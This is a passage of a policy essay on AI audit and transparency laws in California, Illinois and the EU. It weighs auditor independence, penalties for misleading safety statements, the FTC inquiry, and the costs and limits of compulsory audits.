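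The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may conduct audits that state law requires. They may not audit their own work and must tell the client what they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors can therefore apply to an AI developer as soon as they finish auditing it. Many of the best jobs in the field are at AI developers, and an auditor who hopes to get one may be reluctant to write a harsh report.

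The EU comes closest to taking the choice away from the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Act does not require the Commission to test any particular model, so a developer can comply with the Act without anyone outside the company having examined its model.

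### What a false statement costs

Under nearly identical rules in SB 53 and SB 315, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

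A developer has to meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is not enough. Anthropic apparently believed its claim that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". If a court decided that the claim concerned catastrophic risk, it might still ask whether it was reasonable for the company to publish it without adding that its central estimate was only just below 2. A manager could also sincerely repeat an assurance without knowing about contrary evidence in the company's files, as may have happened at Boeing, but the company would find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable.

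The Illinois fines are small relative to company revenue. The highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the smallest company covered by the audit rule takes in within 18 hours. The highest fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, while a developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act. However, the AI Act's fines for misleading information apply to what a developer tells the regulator, not to what it tells the public.

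Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 315, so an injured person can't sue under it. But the law leaves other legal remedies in place, and an audit that criticised the developer would be valuable evidence in a lawsuit for deception. A large developer may worry more about such a lawsuit than about the fine.

At the federal level, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Axios described the subject as AI safety, which could cover anything from advertising claims to the handling of dangerous tests. It also reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. An investigation is not evidence that anyone broke the law, but the FTC can demand internal documents and could compare them with what a company told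 the public. Most outside evaluators can see such documents only with the company's consent.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that the developers who most need one are the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory audits also partly answer Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because a careful developer that pays for an audit, and delays a release to fix what the auditor finds, no longer loses ground to a rival that refuses to be examined. SB 315 would not put all competitors on equal terms, however, because it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Illinois would struggle to enforce it against a foreign developer whose models anyone can download.

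Supporters compare AI audits with financial audits. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told a hearing on the bill that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison is helpful, but accountants work to detailed rules that took decades to develop. In the United States, a public body also inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies, and SB 315 provides for no such inspections.

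The California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that the bill was "premature". It argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would lead to audits of questionable quality and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but evaluators also say that their methods are immature. Illinois avoids some of this difficulty by having auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. Auditors are much more likely to agree about that than about whether a model is dangerous, but it tells the public less about safety.

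Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies that SB 315 covers. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Even if a specialist's time cost $1 million a year, a similar audit would cost about $500,000 in staff time, or 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection, because experts who have to check whether a company filed its documents on time have less time to look for dangerous behaviour in its models.

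Audits can also encourage companies to promise less. California and Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that promises to pause in dangerous circumstances could therefore face a penalty for carrying on, which it could avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures". Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law caused the change, and the company gave other reasons, but its lawyers would have had good grounds to recommend it. The laws make developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but don't stop them from weakening their promises. If the state set minimum requirements, much of this incentive would disappear, but the state would then have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

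The most worrying objection is that a certificate may reassure people more than it should. Suppose 95 per cent of safe developers and 80 per cent of unsafe ones follow their own frameworks. If someone is already 80 per cent sure that a developer is safe, an audit confirming that it follows its framework should make them only about 83 per cent sure. Someone who thinks "independently audited" means that experts found the models safe might be 95 per cent sure, and rely on the models when the evidence does not justify it. California requires its agency to state that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor, but few people who see "audited" in an advertisement will look up the disclaimer.

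This is a reason to improve audits more than to abandon them, because without them people would have only the developer's word, which is usually even weaker evidence. Illinois has until 2028 to improve its version. SB 315 already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could raise those fees and let the state use them to hire the auditors itself, or to have a second team re-check some of their work.
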